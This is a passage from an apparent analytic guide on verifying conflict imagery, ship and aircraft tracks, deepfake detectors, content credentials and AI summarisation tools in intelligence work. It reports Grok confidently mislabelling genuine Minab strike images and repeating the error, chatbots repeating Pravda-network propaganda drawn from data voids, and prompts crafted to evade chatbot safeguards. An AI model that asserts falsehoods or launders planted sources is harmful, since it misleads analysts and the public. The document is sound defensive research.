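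A government with its own spy satellites can still check for itself whether a video is false. But it may not have a picture it can show to the public, a small ally or a sceptical minister's staff, so it could know that the video is false and be unable to prove it to them.

### Ship and aircraft tracks

A track on a shipping map is drawn from radio messages, not photographs of the ship. Ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), an unencrypted system designed to prevent collisions. Volunteers with coastal antennas pass the messages to public tracking sites.

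A false position can therefore enter in several places. GPS interference can make the ship's own equipment broadcast the wrong position. Somebody can also transmit messages in another ship's name, or send an invented report to the website without using a radio. The CREST researchers stressed this last weakness in the case of the false Sevastopol tracks of 2021.

Analysts can check a ship's track by asking for the raw messages and finding out which antennas received them. A warship sailing from Odesa to Crimea should pass within range of several. If only one source reported it, or an antenna too far away to receive its signal did, the track is probably false. Ships also take turns to transmit in fixed time slots, and one technique in CREST's reading list tests whether messages follow that pattern, which someone forging them on a computer may not have reproduced.

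If GPS interference makes a ship report the wrong position, checking the raw messages will not reveal the error, because the ship really did send them. An independent view of the water can, such as the one the Odesa webcams provided in 2021. A radar satellite can provide one at night or through cloud. A missing track is even weaker evidence than a track, because a crew can switch the transmitter off.

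Aircraft broadcast their positions in a similar way, again without encryption, but the raw signal allows a stronger test. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second. If several receivers record exactly when the same message arrived, analysts can use the differences between those times to calculate where the transmitter was, whatever position the message contains. The method needs at least three or four receivers within range, which is common over western Europe but rare over open sea or a battlefield. Military aircraft often do not broadcast at all.

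### What ten minutes, two hours and a day allow

The times below are rough estimates for one experienced analyst with the tools already open. A difficult geolocation can take days.

| Time | What the analyst can do | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | Save the item, watch it to the end, search for older copies of several frames, open the supposed source's own site, compare the claim with a map of the front | "This is an old video" or "the named source did not publish this"; otherwise, only that nobody has verified it |
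| Two hours | Geolocate it, measure shadows and sizes, go through it frame by frame, ask the uploader for the original, look for other angles, telephone someone nearby | Where the background is and roughly when it dates from; often, that someone altered the picture |
| A day | Look for hot spots and seismic records, obtain a later satellite picture and one from a second provider, request raw tracking signals, have a colleague repeat the work | Whether the event left the traces it should have |

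An analyst who has only ten minutes should start with whichever check could settle the matter, even if it normally comes later. For Bilyi Kolodyaz that was the map of the front. For the false Daily Telegraph page it was the newspaper's real front page, and for a reported strike on a port it may be a call to an embassy or a shipping agent there.

The most common mistake at this stage is probably to treat a search that finds no match as a good sign. Ten minutes of searching without a match mostly rules out recycled footage that search engines have already indexed. It doesn't rule out a new fabrication, which becomes somewhat more likely once recycled footage is mostly excluded.

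Two people can save time by splitting the work, with one searching and the other making phone calls. But more staff can't shorten some delays. A satellite passes over a site only when its orbit takes it there, and under Planet's two-week hold, the public archive would have been useless throughout the four days of fighting between India and Pakistan.

### Where the method fails

In closed areas, analysts may have no footage from other angles to compare a video with. *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarises a Columbia Journalism Review interview in which Alison Killing, who investigates visual evidence for the Financial Times, said that footage from Iran and Gaza had dropped dramatically compared with Syria and Ukraine. Having only one person's footage of a large explosion is suspicious in a busy city, but normal where the state has cut the internet or the residents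 have fled. In those places, the analyst may have to report that nobody can verify the video yet.

In night footage, darkness hides landmarks, shadows and smoke, leaving analysts with street lights, the skyline lit by a flash, and the delay between the flash and the bang. After the explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital on the evening of 17 October 2023, news organisations studied the same bystander footage and reached conflicting conclusions. The Associated Press later amended its investigation when new videos appeared, but kept its broader assessment, and the New York Times acknowledged problems with its early coverage. The footage was real but hard to interpret, so tests for fabrication would not have helped.

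An audio recording on its own contains almost nothing that an analyst can check against a map. The analyst can search for an older recording of the same words, ask who made this one and request the full file. If the supposed speaker is a general, the best test is to contact him or someone who was with him at the time. If he can't be reached, which is likely in a coup, the analyst must rely mostly on detection software and a judgement about whether he would say such a thing.

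Fabrications built on real places are the hardest to detect, because each match with reality makes them more convincing. Henk van Ess, a verification expert, describes pictures that are authentic except for one altered detail, such as the badge on a soldier's uniform. The street would geolocate correctly, the shadows would fit the date, and other videos would show the same soldiers on the same corner. But an analyst trying to tell whose soldiers they are would rely on the badge, the one part the forger changed. Only another picture of that badge, or someone who saw it, would expose the change.

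Looking for visual mistakes will probably become less useful. Bern found that altered clips increasingly get past detection software, although visible flaws are still common. The Russian units also read posts mocking their clips for soldiers who float or vanish, so they can avoid those mistakes next time. They cannot edit a satellite company's archive or a stranger's video of the same street, so an agency gains more from arranging access to those before a crisis than from training staff to spot current flaws.

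## Using detectors and content credentials without rejecting real evidence

A detector estimates within seconds whether AI made or altered an item. That speed is tempting when an analyst has only one clip of an event and no one to call, but a detector can miss a fake or flag a genuine item as fake (a false positive). During the 2026 Iran war, people dismissed genuine evidence of the strike on a girls' school in Minab as AI-made, and some investigators used detector results to deny that authentic images were real.

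### How detectors work and what defeats them

A detector gives each file a score, and whoever runs it chooses the score at which a file counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files. Buyers therefore need to know how often the tool flags real material, which a seller's single accuracy figure doesn't show.

*Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) sorts video detectors by the evidence they use. Some measure faint patterns that a generator leaves in the fine detail of a picture. Some use a large image model to compare each frame's general features with those of known fakes. Others measure how a video changes from frame to frame, because generated motion can be inconsistent. The rest use vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, and many of these detectors explain their verdicts in words.

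Compression destroys the fine patterns that some detectors rely on. Each time somebody reposts a video, the platform re-encodes it to save space and discards detail whose loss viewers are unlikely to notice. Liu and colleagues measured the effect using AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random genuine clip, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. WaveRep, a detector that relies on fine patterns, had an AUC of 0.93 before compression and close to 0.5 after five re-encodings. Getting the uploader's original file, which is already part of the manual procedure, is therefore the best way to help a detector of this kind.

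New video generators leave traces that older detectors were not trained to recognize. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on clips of a single person speaking, made with seven recent generators. The detector that had done best on an older set of face swaps and talking faces fell from an AUC of 0.94 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The best result was 0.70. The test was somewhat harsh, because all nine detectors had been trained on a collection of manipulated faces published in 2019. When the researchers retrained one detector on clips from a single new generator, its AUC rose to at least 0.93 on three of the four commercial generators. But it stayed at 0.70 on the fourth, and training on a different generator's clips lowered the average. A buyer should ask what a tool was trained on and when, since an update may help with some generators and not others.

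Partial edits are hard to detect because nearly all of the picture is real. In one case from China, somebody digitally removed two parked vehicles from a photograph of a shopfront and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 detectors and AI models the edited picture and the original, and none of them both accepted the original and rejected the edit. In 17 of 20 such pairs, most of the tools accepted both pictures. An altered badge on a soldier's uniform, Henk van Ess's example, would probably go undetected too. According to Abu-Fadel, van Ess thinks an investigator who relies only on a detector or only on old-fashioned checking will probably fail.

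### Field tests and human accuracy

Earlier tests also found a gap between laboratory and field results. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that the AUC of open-source detectors fell by roughly half on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that circulated on social media in 2024, and that no commercial system reached 90 percent accuracy on it. *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that these figures were markedly lower than vendors' marketing claims. Generators have changed since then, so the 2024 figures are of little use for choosing a detector now.

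Liu and colleagues' test, published in November 2026, is the closest to an analyst's work. It uses 10,000 videos, about 70 percent of them AI-made or altered, and includes footage of war, crime and disasters. The researchers simulated the compression used by platforms such as X, TikTok and WhatsApp on every video. They then measured how many fakes each of 18 detectors caught when set to flag only 1 percent of genuine videos. WaveRep caught the most, at 14 percent, and most of the others caught under 5 percent.

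At its normal threshold, WaveRep caught 12 percent of the fakes and flagged almost no real videos. D3, the detector with the highest AUC, caught 74 percent of the fakes but also flagged 44 percent of the real videos. An agency using the default settings would get far more alarms from D3 than from WaveRep on the same footage.

Conditions typical of war footage made some detectors less accurate. Faults such as unsteady autofocus and sensor noise raised the false-positive rate of the detector D3 by 39 percentage points. Two vision-language detectors missed more fakes when the clips showed war, crime, accidents or disasters, possibly because real footage of such events is also chaotic and low-quality.

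This test may be too pessimistic. Sixty percent of its videos had been re-encoded at least five times, and an analyst who finds an early copy would be more likely to get an accurate result. All 18 detectors are also openly released. A commercial product might do better, but vendors' own figures don't establish that. The detection company AI or Not advertises 98.9 percent accuracy, based on its own evaluation on a public academic data set. Its chief executive told NewsGuard, which rates news sources, that low image quality can contribute to false positives. NewsGuard found that detection tools made errors on images from the Iran war.

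Results for still images are similar. Yu and colleagues collected 600 AI-made or edited images that had circulated, many as evidence for false claims, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Ten dedicated image detectors caught 28 percent of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 12 percent of the genuine photographs. One detector's accuracy, with fakes and photographs weighted equally, averaged 95 percent on eight older tests but was 61 percent on this one.

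People also do poorly. In the study by Shykula and colleagues, an estimated 118 student volunteers recognised 52.6 percent of the fakes and 76 percent of the real clips. One generator started from a frame of a real video, and the volunteers recognised only 25 percent of its clips as fake. They called real clips fake almost as often, 24 percent of the time, so they could barely tell these fakes from real footage. Three of the detectors did fairly well on the same clips, with AUCs of about 0.8, so software can sometimes find traces that people cannot see.

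In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 212 undergraduates labelled 55 percent of 22 clips correctly and 13 AI specialists labelled 52 percent correctly, though 13 people are too few to prove that specialists are no better. The clips came without an account name, a place or a date, which an analyst would normally check first. These figures measure how well people judge clips by eye, and they are a good reason not to count a colleague's remark that a clip "looks AI" as evidence.

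### Why a flagged clip may well be real

Even a much better detector can produce as many false alarms as true ones. Suppose an agency collects 1,000 clips, of which 100 are fake. Its detector catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 10 percent of real clips. It flags 90 of the 100 fakes and 90 of the 900 real clips, so half of the 180 flagged clips are real.

Now suppose that 500 of the 1,000 clips are fake. The same detector flags 450 fakes and 50 real clips, so 90 percent of the flagged clips are fake. The detector is no better than before, but a clip it flags is more likely to be fake because fakes are more common.

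The calculation is shorter with odds. A fake is nine times as likely as a real clip to set off this detector (90 percent against 10 percent), so an alarm multiplies the odds of a fake by nine. Odds of 1 to 9 become even, and even odds become 9 to 1. An analyst can do the same for a single item. A photograph credited to a named agency photographer starts with very low odds of being fake, so it is probably still real after an alarm. A clip from a new account that has already posted two fakes starts with much higher odds.

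The table applies the sum to measured results. The rows come from different tests, so they do not rank the tools.

| Checker | Fakes caught | Real items flagged | Flagged items that are fake, if 10% of all items are | Flagged items that are fake, if 50% are | Unflagged items that are fake, if 10% of all items are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector in the example | 90% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 1% |
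| WaveRep, strict threshold | 14% | 1% | 61% | 93% | 9% |
| D3, default threshold | 74% | 44% | 16% | 63% | 5% |
| Volunteers watching short clips | 53% | 24% | 20% | 69% | 6% |

As the last column shows, a pass from WaveRep lowers the chance that a clip is fake only from 10 percent to 9. An analyst who then writes "the detector found no sign of AI" could reassure readers while giving them almost no evidence that the clip is real.

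Nobody seems to know what share of the clips an agency collects are fake. The French news agency AFP had produced more than 500 debunks about the Iran war by April 2026, and between a fifth and a quarter of them involved AI, according to its report in Al-Monitor (2026). For the fact-checker BOOM, the AI share was about 13 percent in May 2025. Both figures cover only items that fact-checkers had already found false or misleading, so the AI share of everything posted must be lower, unless fact-checkers missed a lot of AI material. The share also changes by the day and by platform. An agency could estimate its own share by thoroughly investigating a random sample of what it collects, including items that nobody suspects.

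A second detector helps less than it seems to, because tools trained on similar material tend to fail on the same items. In the test by Yu and colleagues, at least three quarters of the tools in each of three families accepted the same 96 fakes as real, 16 percent of the total. An analyst can multiply the odds of a fake once for each alarm only if the tools' errors are unrelated. Treating agreement between similar tools as independent confirmation is the same mistake as counting ten television channels that copied one post as ten sources.

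### Content credentials and watermarks

Content credentials, unlike detectors, record where a file came from. They follow the C2PA standard, named after the industry coalition that maintains it. When a camera or program saves a picture, it computes a hash of the image data and puts it in a record with statements about the picture, such as the device, the time, the edits and whether AI was involved. It then signs the record with a secret key, and a certificate links that key to a company or person. Anyone can check the signature without the secret key.

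A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed those statements about that exact file, and that neither has been changed since. It does not prove that the statements are true. A camera with its clock set wrong will sign the wrong date, and a camera pointed at a fake image on a screen will sign the photograph it takes. The signing equipment can also have faults. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a user found a way to make one of its cameras sign a picture that had no credentials. An analyst therefore needs to check the signature, who signed the record, and whether the certificate is still valid.

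Missing credentials do not show that a photo or video is fake. Most cameras and phones in use have never added them, screenshots don't preserve them, and many platforms remove them on upload. A video of an air strike filmed on an old phone and posted on Telegram would almost certainly have none. An agency that accepted only files with credentials would discard most eyewitness footage of a war and keep only what came from people with new equipment.

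Support for content credentials has been growing. Leica sold the first camera with built-in credentials in 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 phones have attached them to photographs since 2025. It is unclear how many of the cameras in use in 2026 sign their pictures, or how many platforms keep the signature intact. An agency can test the platforms it collects from by posting a signed file on each one, downloading it again and checking whether the signature is intact.

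Credentials can also identify AI images, because some generators sign what they make, although a forger can remove these credentials. EU rules that require people to disclose deepfakes apply from 2 August 2026, according to *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026), but a hostile service is unlikely to obey them. X suspends accounts from its payment scheme for posting undisclosed AI videos of conflict. According to Brookings, a think tank in Washington, this policy depends partly on metadata that users can remove.

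An invisible watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the image itself. The main example is Google's SynthID, which OpenAI now uses too. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports that SynthID exposed an AI picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag that Iran's embassy in Austria had published after the Minab strike. Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI* reports that it also exposed a picture of an Iranian footballer holding a pink school bag. Real players had held up bags in memory of the dead, but at other matches.

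A watermark is far better evidence than a detector's score, because a generator was built to add it. But it shows only that a particular company's AI made or processed the file. An AFP report in Dawn describes a widely published photograph of an American pilot kneeling before a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet. The pilot in the image had four fingers on each hand, and the file carried a SynthID watermark. But there was also a video of the encounter, so it seems to have happened, and somebody had apparently used AI to sharpen a real picture. An analyst who treated the watermark as proof that the event was invented would have wrongly concluded that no pilot had come down.

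### The Iran war and the Minab school

A few days after the Minab strike of 28 February, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, newly dug graves. Accounts belonging to Iranians abroad who oppose the government immediately called it AI-generated. Later checks confirmed that the photograph was authentic, according to *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026).

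The suspicion was understandable. Alimardani and Rigot point out that the Iranian state has long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication, and Iranian officials did circulate fakes about this strike, including the schoolbag. But these accounts reached a conclusion without first checking the evidence.

Other people asked Grok, the AI assistant on X. When users claimed that a picture of the destroyed school came from a 2021 attack in Kabul, Grok wrongly confirmed that it was old. It repeated the error for hours and called the media reports a hoax, according to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, as quoted by EBU. Grok also linked a genuine video from Minab to a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. DW's fact-checkers compared the video with footage from Peshawar, which looked entirely different. Users could have made the same comparison by asking Grok for a link to the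 older picture and opening it.

Fakes spread alongside the real evidence. British MP Zarah Sultana shared an image of parents leaning over body bags. Full Fact found that the image was fake, although the strike had happened. An analyst who exposed that image and the schoolbag as fakes might have started to doubt the strike. The Tehran Times' false radar picture carried the same risk.

Evidence other than the disputed pictures settled whether the school had been hit, without anyone having to decide whether the photograph of the graves looked artificial. Journalists in several European newsrooms located the school on satellite images, next to two buildings of the Revolutionary Guards, the Iranian force that guards the political system. They then matched eyewitness videos to the site. Satellite images showed several strikes and burn marks around the school.

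It took longer to establish who was responsible. Some people claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had bombed the school themselves, but an investigation in New Lines Magazine debunked this. The strongest public evidence was the video of the apparent American Tomahawk missile. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by mid-July, when members of Congress demanded them (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

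According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), Bloomberg reported in September that the Pentagon's internal review blamed the strike on flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan is a fierce critic of the administration, and the review is unpublished. If the account is right, old but genuine images contributed to the strike, and no test for fabrication would have caught them.

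According to Brookings, Grok also labelled videos of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as deepfakes, which fuelled rumours about where he was. An adversary that believed such rumours might have misjudged who was in command, as India could have after the false report of a coup in Pakistan. A witness, or a live appearance before outside reporters, would have tested the rumours better than more analysis of the videos.

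The Israeli prime minister's official account posted a 72-second video in which he seemed to address Iranians in Farsi, a language he does not speak. RTVE found that the picture was real and the voice was AI-generated. A detector that flagged the video would have been correct, but an analyst who then dismissed it as a deepfake would have missed a real message from the Israeli government calling on Iranians to overthrow their rulers.

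Some of the false accusations came from people who use verification tools. Brookings refers to several researchers who documented open-source investigators citing supposed AI detection to deny that authentic images were real. Tech Policy Press describes cases in which people used verification tools and methods for purposes other than finding out whether material was true. It is hard to say from the published accounts how common this was. The tactic works because a percentage from a program looks more objective than an opinion, and few readers ask how often the program is wrong.

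Accusations of AI use became more common. Brookings counted more than 5,000 Community Notes on X that mentioned AI in the first weeks of the war. Such notes made up about 7 to 8 percent of all notes written in the preceding two months, compared with 1.5 percent around the 2024 US election. A note that mentions AI may be mistaken, so the count may include real footage that somebody wanted to discredit as well as fakes. As fakes become familiar, genuine evidence becomes easier to deny, an effect researchers call the liar's dividend.

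Mistaking real people for AI creations can harm them. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when strangers accused him of being AI-generated. They pointed to the garbled English embroidered on his blanket, because garbled text is one of the best-known signs of an AI image. Alimardani and Rigot explain that textiles with misspelt English are common in markets where the words are only decoration.

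No public evidence shows that a government rejected the Minab material as AI-made in its assessment. Such a mistake would be even less likely to be discovered than accepting a fake, because the file would contain only a note that somebody had discarded a picture.

### General AI models as image checkers

Despite Grok's errors, general AI models can help check images. They did better than specialist software in the test by Yu and colleagues, where eight of them caught 52 percent of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged under 6 percent of the real photographs. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6 percent of the real photographs. If one in ten images were fake, about 81 percent of the images it flagged would be fake, by the same calculation as earlier.

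Part of the general models' advantage came from captions, watermarks and other parts of the post around the picture. When Yu and colleagues cropped these out of 126 of the fakes, the share that the general models caught fell by about 13 percentage points, while most of the specialist detectors improved. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected a picture of a train because of the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and accepted the same picture once the watermark was removed.

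General knowledge helped too. The Chinese model Kimi K3 rejected an image of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. It would have no such background information about a strike that happened an hour ago. The models' training data may also have included some of the test images and their debunkings. For both reasons, the models would probably do worse on a new fake in a new crisis.

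It also matters whether a model can see what is in the picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions, also found that models were consistently weak on visual tasks that people find easy.

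The 73 percent is a share of errors, and the top five models made few, answering 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Images appeared in 58 percent of the questions, so perception errors were only somewhat overrepresented. Consistency was a bigger problem. Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would answer four versions of a question correctly four times each. On visual questions, the top five did this for 70 to 90 percent of the sets of four versions. More reasoning time helped one of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, greatly with mathematics but barely with vision.

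None of these questions was about whether an image was fake, so the study gives no accuracy figure for image checking. It does show which of a model's observations need checking by eye. If a model rejects a photograph because a shadow falls the wrong way or a launcher has five wheels on one side and four on the other, it may have misjudged the shadow's direction or miscounted the wheels. The newest models interpret images much better than the ones Yu and colleagues tested. On visual questions, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90 percent for consistency and Gemini 3.8 Flash 42 percent. The newest models may therefore be better image checkers too, but someone would have to test them on recent fakes and genuine war photographs to know.

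For now, a general model is most useful for suggesting things an analyst can check, such as the translation of a shop sign, a possible location or a suspicious hand. Its judgment of whether the whole image is real is much less useful. Tal Hagin, an open-source analyst, told PolitiFact that people should always check the sources a chatbot provides and never rely solely on its conclusion. Following that advice would have been enough in the case of Grok and Peshawar.

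### When a detector result may enter an assessment

A workable rule is that analysts may include a detector result in an assessment only if evidence from outside the file supports the same conclusion. They must present the result only as a statement about the file and give the tool's measured error rates on similar files.

"Similar" means the same kind of material with the same kind of damage, such as reposted phone footage shot at night. An agency can test a tool on such material itself by sending clips of known origin through the platforms it collects from and then running the tool on them. The test needs many genuine clips, because even if the tool flags none of 300, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. The agency should repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the tool or an important new generator appears.

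The outside evidence has to concern the same question. For the flag video from Bilyi Kolodyaz, that evidence was the satellite image, which showed that the soldier's size was impossible. A second detector's result would not qualify, and neither would the uploader's bad reputation. A watermark or a valid credential from an AI company is enough by itself to show that AI was involved, but it does not show whether the event happened.

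Analysts can still use a result that doesn't meet the rule to choose which of 200 clips to examine first. They should not use it to delete clips, because a false positive can be corrected later if it has only moved a clip down the queue. If a clip passes the tool's check, they should leave that result out of the assessment unless the tool has been shown to catch most fakes of that kind.

Suppose a detector that wrongly flags one in ten reposted war photographs had flagged the photograph of the graves at Minab. An analyst could fairly write: "One detector flags this photograph as AI-made, but it often flags genuine ones. We have not established whether the photograph is authentic. Satellite images show damage at the school, and our judgement that the school was hit does not depend on the photograph."

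## Using AI tools to collect and summarise open sources

Intelligence agencies use general AI models to read far more public material than their analysts could. An analyst looking at a single post can check the account, the date and the replies, but a summary of 500 posts leaves these out. Somebody therefore has to catch a false item before the tool summarises it, or trace it from the summary back to its source. No agency appears to have published how often its tools include false items in their summaries.

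### What the agencies use

The best-documented tool is OSIRIS, which the CIA's Open Source Enterprise built for all 18 US intelligence agencies. Richard described a platform, almost certainly OSIRIS, that selects and summarises events from the material the unit collects worldwide. According to Popular Science's *The CIA is building its version of ChatGPT*, the plan before launch was for summaries to include citations. Fortune (2024) reported that by May 2024 thousands of analysts were using OSIRIS and could ask its chatbot for more detail. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, said OSIRIS ran on models from several companies but would not name the companies.

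The CIA also uses AI to sort, translate and transcribe material, and OSIRIS summarises the results as well as original documents, according to the Aspen Institute (2024). A translation error can therefore appear in the summary as if it came from the original.

It is unclear how much of this description still holds. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the CIA had renamed the directorate that housed the Open Source Enterprise and taken open-source work out of it. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president also told the agencies to buy AI faster.

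The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He expects AI "coworkers" to draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's standards, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says that no human was involved in the report, a claim Defense One does not make. Neither article establishes whether the report used open sources.

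Much less is public about other agencies. Edwards (2026) reports in *DIA Expands AI, OSINT Efforts for Cyber Intelligence Missions* that DIA's new cyber intelligence centre combines open sources with other intelligence and uses AI to help analysts manage the volume of data. A NATO research group is studying military uses of language models. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), Johansson and Riihonen found that an older version of Microsoft Copilot summarised a handbook and a mission report well. But when they repeated a conversation on another day, its suggestions changed for no apparent reason.

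### How much of the input is false

A claim that 9 percent of the material in open-source work is false has begun to circulate, but the source cited for it does not show this. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* and wrote that misinformation contaminates "professional communities" at that rate. They cite Niu, Stillman and Kruspe (2025), in *OSINT*, for the figure.

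Niu and colleagues searched Twitter for "OSINT" together with "Ukraine" or "Russia", then added accounts that those users had mentioned or retweeted. Users did not have to be professionals to be included. The sample contained about 1,040 users and nearly 2 million tweets from January 2022 to July 2023. They ran two ready-made classifiers on the 1.6 million tweets in nine languages and averaged the scores, with 0 meaning fake and 1 meaning real. Of the tweets, 9.2 percent scored below 0.33.

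Nobody checked those tweets against what had happened. One of the classifiers is called a COVID-19 misinformation detector, and such a tool cannot determine whether a tank column reached Kherson. If the classifiers wrongly gave low scores to 9 percent of true tweets, they would have produced about the same figure even if every tweet had been true. The researchers acknowledge the difficulty and call the result preliminary.

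They also found that some clusters of users had worse scores than others. These differences could help an agency decide whom to check first, but they could also mean that the classifiers react to one side's vocabulary.

The mistake could affect future tools, because Palmieri and colleagues propose test sets that contain false items at this rate. The rate in a random sample of an agency's own collection would be a better basis for these sets.

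### A rumour passing through the system

Suppose a shopkeeper near a Turkish naval base posts a false rumour that the base's commander has resigned, and 40 accounts repeat it. An AI system that collects and summarises public posts could make the rumour look better supported or less certain at each stage.

The tool collects posts by copying them from listed sources and keyword searches. It may copy the rumour without its context, such as a reply from a neighbour who has just seen the commander at work. It can also miss later corrections. A tool that copied the Philadelphia plane-crash footage before X's users attached a correction, and never checked the post again, would have kept the uncorrected version. If the shopkeeper deletes the post an hour later, the agency still has its copy.

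Translation can drop the wording that marks a claim as uncertain. Turkish verbs can take the ending -miş, which often signals that the speaker did not witness the event. "İstifa etmiş" means something like "he has resigned, apparently". Translating it as "he has resigned" presents hearsay as fact.

Next, the tool ranks what it has collected, because nobody can read everything. If it gives more weight to posts that are spreading quickly, the 40 copies push the rumour up the list. Ranking by relevance can put good evidence against the rumour low on the list, such as a notice that the commander will open a school on Tuesday, because the notice is a poor match for a search about his resignation.

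AI tools can group posts about the same event. Labelling a group "one claim, 41 posts, one known origin" makes clear that the copies are not additional evidence, whereas "41 reports" makes them look like confirmation. The tool may also miss reworded or translated copies and show them as a second source. If it groups too broadly and puts a fake picture with a genuine report of the same strike, an analyst who rejects the picture may discard the report too.

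In retrieval, the system fetches documents and bases its answer on them. The analyst's wording affects what it finds. For example, a question about why a commander resigned will match pages that say he resigned, even if he didn't. Reliable pages usually outnumber false ones on a well-covered subject. On a subject with few reliable pages, which researchers call a data void, planted pages may be most of what the system can fetch.

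An AI summary presents an anonymous post and a ministry statement in the same tone, and "a shopkeeper heard" may become "reports indicate". If the agency files the summary with its other material, a search the next day can return it as if it were a new source, which is circular reporting within the agency's own system.

If each of the six stages preserved 95 percent of the expressions of doubt it received, and their errors were unrelated, about 26 percent would be lost by the end. The 95 percent figure is invented, because no agency has published the real rates. The models of 2026 translate and summarise much better than those available when OSIRIS was launched, and will probably keep most expressions of doubt if instructed to. But a better model cannot restore a reply that the collection software never copied.

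An intruder could skip these stages by writing directly into the store of collected material. Starks (2026) reported in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* that the two agencies found a breach of an unclassified system for analysing open sources in November 2026. Starks does not name the system, and there is no public sign that the hackers altered anything. A source said that the exposure was limited and did not involve classified networks. But Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress pointed out that analysts' searches reveal their priorities and blind spots. An adversary who saw those searches would know which subjects the analysts were researching from very few sources.

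### Two audits of the same propaganda network

Pravda, a Moscow-based network of sites that resemble news outlets, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. In spring 2025, two teams tested how often chatbots repeated its false claims. One found that they did so 33 percent of the time, and the other 5 percent.

The higher figure comes from a NewsGuard audit, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false narratives, according to a copy of the audit in the AI Incident Database. The chatbots repeated the false narrative in 33.5 percent of cases, identified it as disinformation in 48.2 percent and gave inconclusive answers in the rest, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

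Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. They put 13 prompts to each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 supported a false claim and 34 cited a Pravda site.

Their choice of prompts explains part of the gap. Three of the 13 prompts concerned claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and none of the answers to these cited Pravda. All 34 citations of Pravda came from prompts on narrow subjects, such as supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard used obscure prompts meant to evade the chatbots' safeguards, and that it did not publish the full set.

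But the prompts cannot explain the whole gap. Five of the 13 prompts came from NewsGuard's own report, and they account for 160 of the 416 answers. Even if all 21 false answers were among those 160, the false-answer rate for those prompts would be only 13 percent. The rest of the difference may come from the choice of chatbots, the exact wording, or how each team judged an answer.

The critics also say that NewsGuard confused repeating a claim with flagging it as disinformation. The breakdown in The Decoder counts claims that the chatbots debunked separately, so this criticism holds only if NewsGuard misclassified individual answers.

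The results also depended heavily on the chatbot. Gemini repeated a false claim in 13.5 percent of its answers and gave 14 of the 21 such answers, while Copilot produced nearly all the Pravda citations. When two copies of Gemini received the same prompt, they disagreed about 17 percent of the time on whether to support the claim, compared with 3 to 4 percent for the other chatbots. Two analysts who asked Gemini the same question could therefore have received one correct answer and one false one.

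Companies have since released much stronger models, so neither percentage applies to the tools of late 2026. But Grok's mistakes about the Minab school show that such errors still happened early that year.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite Pravda because of data voids, which are gaps in reliable online information, and find little evidence that Russia has manipulated the models. Both explanations could be true, because planted pages are most likely to have an effect where reliable ones are missing. NewsGuard's *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) makes a similar point. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an ISD investigation, cites research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting these gaps. A false answer causes the same problem for an agency whether or not anyone intended it.

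The lower estimate is less reassuring for intelligence work. Alyukov and colleagues say that ordinary users are unlikely to see such falsehoods, because doing so takes a highly specific question on a poorly covered topic. Intelligence analysts ask such questions every day, especially early in a crisis.

The way chatbots handled Pravda pages is also a concern. Four of the 34 answers that cited the network used it to support a false claim. Of the other 30, only one identified the site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented its claims as part of "conflicting reports". An analyst who read one of those answers would not have been told anything false, but might have reported an invented claim as a real dispute.

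### Poisoned training documents

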